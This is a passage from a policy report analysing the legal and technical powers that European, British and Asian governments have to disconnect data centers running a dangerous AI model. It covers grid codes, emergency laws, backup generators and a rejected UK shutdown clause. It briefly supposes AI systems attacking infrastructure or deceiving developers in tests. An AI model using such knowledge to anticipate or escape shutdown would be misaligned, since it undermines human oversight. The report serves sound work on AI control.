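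These compensation rules cover payments between states. They don't give a data center a general right to compensation when its own country cuts it off in a domestic shortage. That depends on national law and the data center's contract. A week without power could cost an AI developer a great deal, so its lawyers would probably look for a claim under one or the other.

### An order aimed only at AI computing

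Neither regulation gives a government a basis for disconnecting a data center to stop a dangerous AI model while the grid is working normally. The emergency code requires a threat to the grid before a customer can be disconnected, and the risk-preparedness regulation requires an electricity shortage. Neither mentions national security as a reason for disconnection.

Two kinds of AI emergency could meet the conditions. One is an AI system attacking the grid. The European Parliament and Council require countries to plan for malicious attacks, and an attack that was about to cause a shortage would count as a crisis. The other is a training cluster whose own demand disturbs the grid. According to ENTSO-E, the power draw of AI training can swing by 30 to 60 percent within milliseconds, so a 500 MW cluster's demand could rise or fall by 150 to 300 MW almost instantly. Regular swings can also set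 off oscillations that spread over a wide area. An operator that traced a dangerous disturbance to one data center would have good grounds to disconnect it, but only until the owner smoothed out the load.

A government might instead wait for a real shortage and put AI data centers first on the list of customers to disconnect. The ban on discrimination doesn't require operators to treat every customer identically, so they can favor a hospital over a factory because the harm from a cut is different. A government could reasonably argue for cutting AI training early, because a run can resume from its last checkpoint. But this would be hard to apply, because more than half of Europe's data center capacity belongs to companies that rent out space and don't control what their tenants compute. A grid operator would find it easier to justify cutting large sites that have their own generators, but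 those sites would keep computing on generator power.

Most legal checks come after the customer has been disconnected. Under the emergency code, the transmission operator must explain a manual disconnection to the regulator within 30 days. A customer can complain to the regulator, which has two months to decide and can take another two if it needs more information. After an electricity crisis, the government has three months to report on what it did and justify any forced measures. A government willing to invent a grid emergency could therefore keep a site disconnected for weeks before a regulator ruled against it, unless a national court intervened sooner. But the operator's managers would have to sign the false explanation, and many would refuse.

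Relying on national security law would be more honest and probably legally stronger. The Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states, and a cut made for that reason isn't a measure to ease an electricity crisis, so the last-resort rule wouldn't apply. Some EU law still would, though. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about surveillance, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A data center's owner could argue that the cut violated its property rights or was disproportionate.

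An order against one named site, backed by evidence of serious danger and limited to a few days, would have a much better chance in court than an order against all AI computing. Europe has around 2 GW of AI capacity, about a sixth of the 12.7 GW of computing equipment in its data centers. A government that cut off all data centers to be sure of stopping the AI would therefore mostly stop ordinary services. Each country's emergency laws determine whether ministers can issue the narrower order.

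### New connection rules for large computing loads

European work on data centers in 2025 and 2026 has mostly dealt with data centers leaving the grid when operators need them to stay, rather than with operators disconnecting them. The best-known European cases are the sudden losses of demand in Ireland. According to ENTSO-E, most European countries have no standard requiring large consumers to support the grid during a fault. Uptime Institute's *Draft grid rules position data centers as active grid participants* (2026) counts at least six initiatives by grid operators and standards bodies to write such rules.

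The current EU-wide code on demand connection dates from 2016. ACER sent the Commission a proposed revision in December 2023, but the draft contains nothing specific to data centers, according to Giner (2026) in *ENTSO-E Updates*. The Commission has chosen to finish the rules for generators first, and published a draft of them on 8 July (Europalov, *Nettkode om nettilknytning av generatorer (revisjon)*, 2026). A Commission official said in March that the demand code would come next but could give no timeline, according to the minutes of the Grid Connection European Stakeholder Committee (2026).

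In a nonbinding position paper, ENTSO-E (2025), the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, recommended that its members put minimum requirements for data centers into national rules as soon as possible. The paper covers data centers connected at more than 1,000 volts, including many that the emergency code doesn't treat as significant grid users.

Most of the recommendations would keep data centers connected. Data centers should stay connected through voltage dips and then return to between 80 and 100 percent of their earlier demand within 0.5 to 5 seconds. Each operator would set the exact figures. Data centers should also tolerate a frequency change of 2 Hz per second over half a second, twice the rate in Ireland's new rule. Operators could limit the size of the regular swings in demand that AI training causes.

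Two other recommendations would affect how much power a site draws. The first would let the operator limit how quickly a data center's consumption rises or falls. This would smooth out sudden jumps, but a site that increased its demand slowly enough could still use all the power in its contract.

The second would make data centers cut their demand automatically when the frequency falls below 49.8 Hz, or 49.5 Hz in Ireland and the Nordic countries. They would have half a second to respond. The size of the cut would depend on a setting called the droop, which the operator would choose from a range of 2 to 12 percent. On the continental grid, the usual formula gives

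share of demand cut = (49.8 − frequency) ÷ (50 × droop).

With a droop of 5 percent, a data center drawing 100 MW would cut 12 MW at 49.5 Hz and 32 MW at 49.0 Hz, the frequency at which the relays begin to disconnect other customers. With the strictest setting, 2 percent, it would cut 80 MW at 49.0 Hz. The site could probably cover much of this from its batteries for a few minutes, so the chips might not slow down. As with the relays, the grid's frequency would trigger the cuts, and none of ENTSO-E's recommendations would let an operator reduce a site's demand whenever it chose.

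The industry objects to the pace of change more than to the principle. Lex Coors of the European Data Centre Association told the stakeholder committee that existing data centers can't yet give the grid the instant support operators want, because they would need different battery systems and switchgear. He asked for a transition period and for rules that focus on new sites. An ENTSO-E representative replied that people were confusing selling flexibility on the electricity market, which is voluntary, with connection requirements, which exist to keep the grid stable.

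Some countries have gone ahead on their own. Finland's grid operator, Fingrid, asked for comments in the summer of 2025 on its draft *KJV2026 Grid code specifications for demand connections* (2025), and Belgium's operator held a consultation that December. ACER found in a review of Europe's electricity supply that some member states already require large loads to be flexible. The Commission has taken a gentler approach, and its plan for digital technology in the energy sector relies on voluntary agreements to fit data centers into the power system, according to Freitas (2026), in *Focus on data centers, grids as EU outlines energy-sector digitalization push*.

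The equipment installed to meet these rules could still be useful to a government later. If a data center can cut its demand within half a second of a drop in frequency, its controls could probably also respond to a signal from the grid operator. National rules could require that signal, and building it into new sites would cost less than adding it to old ones. National regulators would have to agree, because they are responsible for fixing or approving at least the methods behind connection terms, as ACER (2025) notes in its draft of the demand code. They would need a reason related to the grid, or a new law that let them act for a different reason. The signal would also have to switch off the computers themselves, not just reduce the power the site takes from the grid.

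## Emergency powers in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain

Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin have Europe's largest clusters of data centers. Engineers in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain could disconnect a big site within minutes, but the four countries' laws differ on who can order them to do so and for what reasons. The three EU members apply the EU's emergency rules alongside their own laws, while Britain now relies on its own.

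### Who owns the grid operators

| Operator | Area | Owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50Hertz | Eastern Germany and Hamburg | Belgian grid group Elia (80%), German state bank KfW (20%) |
| Amprion | Western Germany | Mostly insurers and pension funds |
| TenneT Germany | North Sea coast to Bavaria | Dutch state, with the German state and private investors buying in |
| TransnetBW | Baden-Württemberg | Mainly the power company EnBW, which regional public bodies control |
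| RTE | France | State-owned power company EDF (50.1%) and two public financial institutions |
| TenneT Netherlands | Netherlands | Dutch state |
| NESO | Great Britain | British state |

Unlike the other operators, Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances the system without owning any lines. Three private groups own the British transmission network: National Grid in England and Wales, and companies belonging to Iberdrola and SSE in Scotland. NESO tells them what it needs, and staff at these companies or at a local network company do the switching.

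The local networks have a different mix of owners. A company controlled by the city supplies Frankfurt, and a subsidiary of EDF supplies Paris. Dutch provinces and municipalities own Liander, which serves Amsterdam. The distribution companies around London are private.

A state that owns a grid operator usually can't run it from a ministry. EU law separates transmission from the production and sale of electricity, so EDF may not interfere in the daily operation of RTE, the French grid operator, even though it owns half of the company. The Dutch finance ministry holds the TenneT shares, while a different ministry makes energy policy. These governments can replace directors over time, but owning shares gives a minister no more right to give the control room orders than a private shareholder has.

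### Germany: a strong grid power and a confusing crisis law

Under Section 13 of Germany's Energy Industry Act, transmission operators must start with ordinary tools such as reserves, rerouting and paid reductions when the grid is in danger. If those aren't enough, they have both the right and the duty to change how much electricity customers take, including cutting it to zero. They don't need an order from a minister, and they warn the affected companies in advance only where possible. Distribution companies must carry out their instructions.

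The act also suspends the operator's duty to supply while the danger lasts and frees it from liability for customers' financial losses. The exemption covers only cuts made to protect the grid. An operator that disconnected a 100 MW data center at a minister's informal request, when the grid was not in danger, could face a very large claim, so its lawyers would want a different legal basis in writing.

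Germany's Energy Security Act of 1975 gives the government wider powers in a supply crisis. The cabinet must first declare that the energy supply is in immediate danger or already disrupted. An official called the load distributor can then ration electricity and, under an ordinance of 1982, exclude individual consumers from supply. The load distributor could therefore cut off a single data center, whereas most rationing laws apply to regions or industries.

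It is less clear who would sign the letter. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates the grids, is normally the federal load distributor in a supply crisis. But the Bundesminister für Wirtschaft's *Verordnung über die Sicherstellung der Elektrizitätsversorgung*, an older ordinance that still appears in legal databases, gives the federal role to the economics ministry and the regional roles to the states' economic authorities. States can delegate some of this work to municipalities. The two sets of rules may be meant for different crises, since Germany has separate laws for preparing the economy for war.

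In its statement on reforming the act, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiesicherungsgesetzes 1975* (2022), the German utilities' association BDEW asked lawmakers to clarify how the agency's tasks relate to those of the states. A research paper for the Bundestag (2026) still had a chapter on which powers belong to the federation and which to the states in an energy crisis. The cabinet could settle the question quickly by decree, but it would be better to know the answer beforehand.

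Germany came close to this kind of rationing after Russia reduced its gas deliveries in 2022. The network agency built an online platform with data on large gas users so that it could decide whom to cut off. The government declared the second of three alert levels but never the third, which would have let the agency issue orders. Germany has less in place for rationing electricity.

German courts have been fairly generous to the government under this act. In September 2022 the economics ministry put the German subsidiaries of Rosneft, the Russian oil company, under the network agency's control. The Federal Administrative Court upheld the decision six months later. But the ruling depended on a threat to fuel supplies, so it offers little support for using the act against a dangerous AI model when electricity is plentiful.

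### Frankfurt and the police

Germany has no national list of protected electricity customers like the one in Britain. In a shortage, distribution companies would disconnect areas in turn, and hospitals would rely heavily on their own generators. A Frankfurt data center therefore has no special right to stay on, though it might keep its power if it shared a line with a site the distribution company wanted to spare.

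Disconnecting a Frankfurt campus without cutting power to its neighbors should be technically easy if it has its own 110,000-volt substation, as many of the larger ones do. Smaller sites on shared medium-voltage cables would need more care. The Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 created a public register of data centers with connections of 300 kW or more, which would help officials find the addresses but not identify which sites run AI.

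Harm to other customers in the same building is harder to avoid. Frankfurt's data centers house DE-CIX, one of the world's largest internet exchanges, whose equipment is spread over many sites. Banks and cloud companies rent much of the remaining space. Cutting power to a shared campus could do more damage to these customers than to an AI developer with copies of its models elsewhere.

The police law of the state of Hesse is probably a better basis for action than either energy act in an emergency that has nothing to do with electricity. It lets the authorities take the measures needed to avert a danger to public safety. They could order the operator to shut down the computers and generators, and use force if it refused. They would need facts showing that harm was likely. Evidence that a model was breaking into other companies' servers would probably be enough, but a report that it had deceived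 its developers in a test might not.

An objection doesn't suspend an urgent measure taken by police officers, so the computers would normally stay off while an administrative court considered the operator's request for emergency relief. The police would also have to choose the mildest measure that worked. If the company could isolate the model safely, disconnecting a whole campus would be hard to defend.

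### France: fast contracts and a broad clause

RTE can disconnect customers when the grid is in danger, and Enedis, the EDF subsidiary that runs most local networks, carries out rotating cuts on RTE's instructions. A ministerial order of 1990 protects essential signals and street lighting, hospitals and other places where a loss of power would endanger lives, and industrial plants that an interruption would damage, especially those that matter to national defense. The prefects, who represent the central government in each department, draw up the local lists of protected customers. They can also keep a second list of customers who get some protection if enough power is left.

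The order doesn't mention data centers. An operator would have to persuade the prefect that a cut would endanger lives or damage an important installation, which would be hard if the site had working generators.

France made its most detailed plans for rotating cuts for the winter of 2022/23, when many of its nuclear reactors were out of service, but the cuts were not needed. A public warning system would have announced a serious risk three days ahead, and households could have checked at 5 p.m. whether their area was on the next day's list. Each cut would have lasted about two hours. Central Paris would have lost relatively little power because many of its lines also feed hospitals and other priority customers. A data center on one of those lines would have kept its power even if it was not a priority customer itself.

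RTE has also used a much faster method, paying large industrial sites for the right to interrupt their power within seconds. On 10 January 2019, when the frequency across continental Europe fell to about 49.8 Hz, this arrangement cut roughly 1.5 GW of French industrial demand. The factories had agreed to it and installed the equipment beforehand. A similar contract with AI data centers would give RTE a tested switch for cutting grid power to each site, although the sites' backup generators would still start as usual.

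The French Energy Code has a broader clause than most electricity laws. The energy minister may take temporary safeguard measures in a serious energy market crisis, when the networks are under threat, or when people's safety is threatened. The last ground doesn't mention a shortage, so a minister could argue that a dangerous AI model threatens people and that disconnecting its data center is a safeguard measure.

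That reading is untested. Judges could well decide that the threat to people has to come from the electricity system, because the clause sits among rules on electricity supply and its example of a safeguard measure is suspending permits for power plants. The minister might do better to combine the clause with the prefects' general powers. In an urgent threat to public safety, a prefect can requisition goods and services and order people to do what is necessary, which could include sending a technician to turn off the generators.

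French courts can also react quickly. When an operator claims that the state has committed a serious and plainly illegal infringement of a fundamental freedom, an administrative judge normally has 48 hours to rule. The ruling would come too late to prevent a cut, but it could end one within two or three days, about as long as the generators at an ordinary site would last.

Many of the data centers around Paris are in dense suburbs to the north, where they share the local network with homes and offices. But the biggest sites have dedicated high-voltage connections, so RTE or Enedis could isolate them. Newer AI projects should be even easier to isolate. One campus planned at Fouju, southeast of Paris, is supposed to reach 1.4 GW. A site that large would need its own connection to the transmission network, and RTE would know which breakers supplied it.

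### The Netherlands: limits on new sites

The Netherlands is best known for refusing new data centers, which is a form of connection control. Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving them in July 2019. They resumed approvals a year later, with limits on location and power. Amsterdam allowed growth of 670 MVA by 2030, mostly in existing clusters. In 2025 it decided to admit no new sites until at least 2030.

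After Meta proposed a very large campus in the farming town of Zeewolde, the Dutch national government froze permits for the largest data centers in February 2022, and Meta dropped the project. Since 2024, national planning rules have barred data centers that cover more than 10 hectares and have a connection of 70 MW or more, except in Eemshaven on the northeast coast and Middenmeer north of Amsterdam. Google already had a data center in each area, and Microsoft had one in Middenmeer.

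These rules still allow a fair amount of AI computing. A 60 MW site on a small plot falls below both thresholds. It could run the equivalent of about 54,000 H100s, based on the ratio of chips to power at Microsoft's Atlanta site and 30 percent overhead. The planning rules also do not apply to existing sites.

Grid congestion has had a wider effect than the planning rules. Thousands of Dutch companies are waiting for new or larger connections because the networks have no spare capacity at busy times. The regulator lets grid companies give priority to certain applicants, such as the police, hospitals and projects that relieve congestion. Ordinary data centers don't get this priority.

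### Dutch power over running sites

Congestion has given TenneT some operational control, through contracts. Since 2025, a customer on its high-voltage network can accept a cheaper connection that guarantees transport for only 85 percent of the hours in a year. TenneT can restrict the customer during the rest, with notice the day before. That is

0.15 × 8,760 h = 1,314 hours

a year, or nearly 55 days, more than four times the 300 hours that Hydro-Québec reserves for cryptocurrency mines. A data center with generators or big batteries might find the discount attractive. TenneT may use the right only to manage congestion, and an AI developer in a hurry would probably pay for a firm connection if it could get one.

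In a grid emergency, TenneT, the Dutch transmission grid operator, can order distribution companies and large customers to cut demand. Where the network allows a choice, power goes first to public order, safety and health services, then to critical industrial processes and basic utilities, and then to everyone else. A data center that runs emergency communications might qualify for the top group, but a hall full of AI chips would probably be in the last.

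The Dutch power that best fits an AI emergency belongs to mayors. Under the Municipalities Act, a mayor who has serious reason to fear a disaster can issue any order necessary to limit the danger, and can depart from ordinary law but not from the constitution. When a disaster threatens several municipalities, the chair of the safety region, who is one of the mayors, takes over. The law is meant for events such as floods, riots and chemical fires, but its wording is broad enough to cover a dangerous computer system. An order to the data center's operator could also cover its backup generators.

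But each mayor has authority over only a small area. The Amsterdam cluster extends into Haarlemmermeer, which belongs to a different safety region, and the large sites in Middenmeer and Eemshaven are in two others. A national shutdown would require either four regional chairs to act at about the same time or the cabinet to activate wider emergency laws. A mayor would also rely heavily on information from the intelligence services or an AI lab. The data center's operator could ask a judge for interim relief, and the judge could hear a very urgent request the same day.

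Cutting power to data centers is physically simpler in Middenmeer and Eemshaven than in Amsterdam. The large cloud campuses in those two places stand apart and draw enough power to need dedicated connections. At Amsterdam Science Park, data centers share the area with university laboratories and part of the city's internet exchange. Liander could still disconnect a building that has its own cables, but its engineers would have to check what else those cables supplied.

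### Britain: the rota

Britain has the most detailed public plan of the four countries. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2026) explains how the country would share out electricity in a long shortage. The energy secretary decides whether to use it and sets the depth and length of the cuts. NESO turns this into a schedule and instructs the network companies, which must have their procedures ready within 24 hours of the decision.

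The plan divides each local network into 18 load blocks, which exclude protected sites and each have about 5 percent of demand. The companies disconnect the blocks in turn for about three hours at a time. NESO normally proposes the next day's rota by 2 p.m., the energy department confirms it by 3 p.m., and the companies get their detailed instructions by 5:30 p.m. The new rota starts at 12:30 a.m.

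The rota would be a poor way to stop AI training. If four of the 18 blocks had to be off at once, each block would lose power for 5 hours and 20 minutes a day. A 60-day training run in a hall without generators would then take about 77 days, plus the time lost in restarting. Keeping one block off continuously would require a different instruction and would black out every home and shop in that block. A single block uses about twice as much electricity as all of Britain's data centers.

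Industry now has a faster version for short notice, the Demand Control Rotation Protocol, which needs no ministerial order. NESO developed it for short gaps in supply, such as during an evening peak, and is keeping the full text secret for national security reasons. According to *Distribution Code DCRP MP 25 06 Authority decision* (2026) from Ofgem, the energy regulator, distribution companies must have eight load blocks ready for disconnection within 8 hours of NESO activating the protocol and fourteen within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable. They hold back the other four, about 20 percent of demand, for emergencies too sudden for a rota. Ofgem approved the protocol with effect from 13 August 2026, according to its notice on *GC0176 Grid Code and DCRP/MP/25/06 Distribution Code proposed changes* (2026).

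### Whether London's data centers are protected

The British government has classed data centers as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). A data center must still apply to join the list of sites that keep their power in a shortage. Under the emergency code, it qualifies only if it is vital to essential services and the technology department sponsors its application.

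The applicant must also show that it has no standby generators and can't install any, or that generators alone couldn't keep the essential service running. Most conventional data centers have full backup and would fail this test. An AI data center without generators would pass only if it could explain why it couldn't have bought some. Saving money would be a weak explanation, and training a model is unlikely to count as an essential service. The rule therefore tends to leave AI sites exposed to power cuts, although its purpose is to reserve scarce protection for customers with no alternative.

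A protected site must still cut its consumption to the minimum needed for its critical function. For example, a data center protected because it runs hospital records would be expected to turn off an AI cluster in the next hall, as far as reasonably practicable.

Under the code, a site normally needs a "discrete feeder" to join the list. This is a high-voltage circuit that serves only that site, so the network company can keep it on while switching off the circuits around it. The company could also use the circuit to disconnect the site while the neighborhood stays on. If other customers share the circuit, the code calls their demand "associated load" and allows a marginal amount of it when a company protects a site. Engineers disconnecting a site would likewise have to decide how much associated load to cut off with it.

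Slough, west of London, has one of the densest groups of data centers in Europe, and there is another group in the Docklands in east London. Large campuses there usually have dedicated circuits, so the local grid company could disconnect them individually. Older sites that rent out space serve many tenants through one connection. Several of those in the Docklands are also important points where internet networks connect to each other, so they are poor candidates for cutting power to the whole site.

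British data centers have about 2 GW of capacity and use around 2.5 percent of the country's electricity. Clark and colleagues report that the government wants about 6 GW by 2030 and has chosen five AI Growth Zones, each able to support more than 500 MW. Sites of that size would be easier to identify and disconnect than rented halls in Slough. But under a voluntary agreement published in October 2026, "exceptionally strategic" data centers may run on-site power plants, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection, and during that time they would have no grid supply to cut.

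### What British ministers can order

Two older laws let ministers go beyond the rota. Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989, in *Part III Miscellaneous and Supplemental* (2022), lets the energy secretary direct a licensed electricity company to do, or not do, a particular thing. The minister must consult the company first and put the direction in writing. The company must obey even if this conflicts with its other duties under the act. If national security requires it, the minister can keep the direction secret from Parliament and forbid the company to disclose it.

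The direction must protect electricity installations or reduce the effects of a "civil emergency". The act defines this as a natural disaster or other emergency that, in the minister's opinion, is disrupting electricity supplies or may be likely to. This test is much easier to meet than those in Ireland or the EU. If the security services believed that an AI system could attack power stations, a minister could reasonably conclude that supplies might be disrupted. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would be much harder to bring under this definition.

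Section 96 also applies to anyone who generates electricity under an exemption from licensing, which probably includes a data center owner running diesel generators on site. If so, the minister could direct the network company to disconnect the data center and the owner to keep the generators off. Nobody appears to have tested this reading.

The *Energy Act 1976* gives ministers broader powers, but using them takes more steps. It lets ministers regulate or prohibit the production, supply, acquisition or use of electricity and petroleum products. Ministers could therefore ban an AI site from running its computers on power from any source and stop its diesel deliveries. To use these powers in full, the government needs an Order in Council, a formal decision by the monarch on ministers' advice. This requires an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies.

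During a miners' strike in early 1974, Britain used an earlier version of this law to limit most businesses to three days of electricity a week for about two months. The government relied mainly on rules backed by penalties, so engineers didn't have to disconnect each firm. Under the present code, ministers could still order firms to cut consumption by a percentage. They could also make electricity suppliers list the sites that use more than a given amount, which would be a quick way to find large data centers.

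For an AI emergency with no link to energy, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is probably the best fit. It allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can. Ministers must show that the regulations are urgent, necessary and proportionate, and Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving them. They lapse after 30 days at most. No government has used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

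A data center could challenge any of these orders in the High Court, which can hear urgent applications at night. Judges usually defer to ministers on national security, but they would check whether the statute allowed the order. The words "in the opinion of the Secretary of State" make an order under section 96 easier to defend than one under a law that requires proof of a shortage.

### The rejected kill switch

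Some British politicians wanted a power designed for AI. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a June Commons debate and includes a proposed clause on "last-resort" powers. The clause would have allowed regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of a data center or an AI system running there. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. If an operator failed to comply, officials could have closed the premises or turned the systems off themselves.

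This would have solved several problems that a grid cut does not. The order would cover the computers whatever their source of power, and the exercises would show how long a shutdown takes. A site could reopen only after an investigation and measures to prevent a repeat. The minister would have to report to Parliament within a week, and the High Court could vary or cancel the requirements and award compensation.

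The definitions were narrow, though. An emergency existed only if an important network or information system had already been compromised, at least partly because of the AI. The AI also had to be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A model still in training, which only its developers could use, would not have met this condition, even though a power cut would be most effective during training.

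In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea within days, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same model was available or under development elsewhere (BBC report reposted in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

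That is a good argument against expecting a British shutdown to stop a model permanently, since most large clusters are in other countries. It is weaker when a system is attacking British infrastructure from a British data center, because stopping those computers for a day could limit the damage even if other copies survived abroad.

The government instead proposed a milder amendment on 19 October to help officials understand AI cyber incidents and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported that the bill was still before Parliament in mid-November, with a major vote due on the 24th. Another part of the bill would let ministers issue national security directions to the operators it regulates. Depending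 on the final wording, that power might cover some of what the rejected clause was for.

### Ownership or emergency law

In Germany, insurers and pension funds own most of the grid operator Amprion, while public bodies control another operator, TransnetBW, through EnBW. Both have the same duties under section 13 and the same protection from liability, and neither has the authority to cut power when the grid is healthy. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect public ownership to make TransnetBW disconnect an AI site sooner than Amprion would.

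In Britain and the Netherlands too, state ownership of the grid seems to matter less than a legal power to give orders. The Dutch state owns all of TenneT, but the energy minister has no well-tested way to make it cut off a particular customer for reasons unrelated to the grid. In Britain, private companies would open most of the breakers, but section 96 obliges them to follow a minister's written direction. Parliament passed that section in the same act that privatized the industry, presumably because ministers were about to lose their influence as owners.

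Emergency law is therefore the better predictor in these four countries, at least for the hours between a government's decision and the disconnection. A British minister who could honestly link the danger to electricity supplies might get a site disconnected the same day. In Germany and the Netherlands, the quickest lawful order would probably come from the police or a mayor and go to the data center itself. France's safety clause could be as fast as Britain's section 96 if the courts accepted the broad reading, but a minister would find out whether they did only after using the clause.

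Public ownership could still matter when the law is unclear. State-appointed managers may be more willing to act on an order of doubtful legality and leave the courts to rule on it later, as the heads of China's grid companies probably would. But European managers face personal and corporate liability, and independent regulators would review their actions. A government that wanted to cut power quickly would gain more from agreeing on the wording of an order with its grid operator in advance than from buying shares in the operator.

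## Grids run by one dominant utility in Asia and the Gulf

Singapore, Peninsular Malaysia, South Korea, Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia each have one state-controlled company that owns nearly all the high-voltage lines. Japan has ten regional networks. Dealing with only one grid company spares a government some handovers, which probably saves minutes or at most a few hours. The government's legal powers usually make a bigger difference.

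| Place | Main network company | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | SP PowerAssets | Singapore government, through the investment company Temasek |
| Peninsular Malaysia | Tenaga Nasional | State-linked investment and pension funds |
| South Korea | Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) | Government and a state bank, with 51% |
| Abu Dhabi | TRANSCO, part of the energy company TAQA | Abu Dhabi government |
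| Saudi Arabia | National Grid, part of Saudi Electricity Company | Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund, with about 75% |
| Japan | Ten regional companies | Mostly private shareholders, though the state controls Tokyo's |

### Singapore's emergency powers

SP PowerAssets alone owns and operates Singapore's transmission and distribution networks, according to S&P Global Ratings' *SP PowerAssets Ltd*. Temasek owns all of SP PowerAssets' parent company, and Moody's *Temasek Holdings (Private) Limited* (2026) confirms that the government owns all of Temasek. Generation is more competitive, with 21 licensed companies, according to *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Moncrieff, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The regulator, the Energy Market Authority (EMA), also runs the control room that balances the system. In Ireland, by comparison, the regulator and the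 grid operator are separate bodies, and neither takes orders from a minister.

Section 39 of Singapore's *Electricity Act 2001* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2001) is unusually broad. It lets an electricity company cut off anyone's supply immediately if it believes an emergency requires it. The reasons can include public safety or other "reasons affecting public interest", and the section doesn't require a shortage or a fault. The company gives written notice afterwards and isn't liable for the customer's losses. The drafters probably had fires and dangerous wiring in mind, and nobody seems to have used the section against a computer system. But an AI model attacking hospitals from a Singapore data center would fit its wording much better than that of any of the European electricity laws.

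Section 39 leaves the decision to the electricity company, so a minister would have to persuade SP PowerAssets that there was an emergency. However, the minister can give orders to EMA. Section 8 of Singapore Statutes Online's *Energy Market Authority of Singapore Act 2001* (2001) allows this in a public emergency or in the interests of public security, national defense or relations with another government. EMA must obey even if the direction conflicts with its other duties, and the minister can keep the direction secret. A certificate signed by the minister is conclusive evidence that there was an emergency. A data center's lawyers could therefore contest little beyond whether EMA and the grid company had the power to carry out the order.

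EMA has newer powers to ration electricity, which took effect on 1 July 2025, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Partial commencement of Energy Transition Measures and Other Amendments Act 2024* (2025). If a shortage exists or is likely, or the grid's security is under threat, EMA can order a person or class of people to use less electricity or none. It needs the minister's approval but doesn't have to consult or warn anyone. It can also order people not to generate electricity, which few other electricity laws allow, so one direction could cover both a data center's grid supply and its diesel generators.

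If the customer ignores the direction, EMA can have the grid company disconnect the site, but only after at least six hours' written notice. The maximum fine is S$50,000 (about US$39,000), plus S$250 a day. A data center renting out 45,000 H100s at US$2 an hour each would earn the maximum fine back in 26 minutes. The penalty can also include up to three years in prison, which would worry the data center's managers more than the fine.

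Singapore's rationing powers would be hard to use against AI when electricity is plentiful. Tan (2024), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Wrap-Up Speech by 2M Tan See Leng on the Energy Transition Measures* that rationing was a last resort, for example in a severe fuel shortage. Singapore then had 27 percent more generating capacity than it needed at peak. Medical services, telecommunications and residents' daily needs would get priority. The government refused to promise compensation, according to MTI and EMA's *Proposed Amendments to the Energy Market Authority of Singapore Act*. The law also protects a customer who breaks an electricity contract by obeying a direction.

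The same reform makes it harder for the state to lose control of the grid by accident. Parliament of Singapore's *Energy Transition Measures and Other Amendments Bill* (2024) requires an owner to get EMA's approval before its stake in a key grid company falls below 75 or 50 percent. EMA must also approve the company's chief executive and directors. Because they owe their jobs partly to the regulator, they would probably be quick to agree with it that there was an emergency.

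### Singapore's 200 MW by application

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and held a pilot round for 80 MW in 2023. In December 2025, two government agencies, the Economic Development Board (EDB) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, offered at least 200 MW more, according to EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025). Companies had until 31 March 2026 to apply, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application DC-CFA2*.

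The agencies received more than 20 proposals. In August they provisionally gave 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). The winners must support Singapore's AI industry and get at least half of their power from green sources such as biomethane, low-carbon ammonia or solar panels on the buildings. The agencies will consider another round in 18 to 24 months.

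This form of connection control doesn't affect the roughly 1.4 GW of data centers Singapore already had. But it gives officials an unusually good record of the new sites, because they chose each company and know what it promised to build. At the ratio of chips to power in Microsoft's Atlanta data center, a 50 MW site full of AI chips could run the equivalent of about 45,000 H100s.

All four sites will be on Jurong Island, an industrial island off the southwest coast. Guards already check everyone who drives in on the only road link, so police could easily stop fuel trucks. But the island has oil refineries, so a data center might buy diesel from a neighbor. If a site burns ammonia or biomethane in its own power plant, officials would also have to shut down that plant.

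### Tenaga and the data centers of Johor

Tenaga Nasional owns the transmission network and nearly all of the distribution network in Peninsular Malaysia. The national control room is a separately managed unit inside the company. The Borneo states of Sabah and Sarawak have their own utilities, but almost all the large data centers are on the peninsula. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by the regional economic research office AMRO, reports that Johor went from almost no data centers in 2020 to about 80 percent of the country's operating capacity in 2024, partly because of the moratorium in neighboring Singapore.

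By early 2026, Tenaga was supplying 36 data centers with about 4.5 GW of planned capacity, and 23 more with 3.8 GW were under construction, according to Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* (2026). The operating sites so far use much less than their planned capacity. The government expects data centers to use 7 percent of electricity this year and 31 percent, or 73 TWh, in 2035. Scaling the 2035 figures down to this year's peak of 21.3 GW puts average data center demand at a little over 1 GW, about a quarter of the 4.5 GW planned. An order to stay below half of contracted capacity would therefore barely affect most sites.

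Tenaga could probably disconnect all of Johor's data centers today without much trouble. Together they draw about as much power as one of the peninsula's largest generating units produces, and the grid has to be able to survive the sudden loss of such a unit. Losing demand is a different problem from losing supply, so operators might still disconnect the sites in two or three steps.

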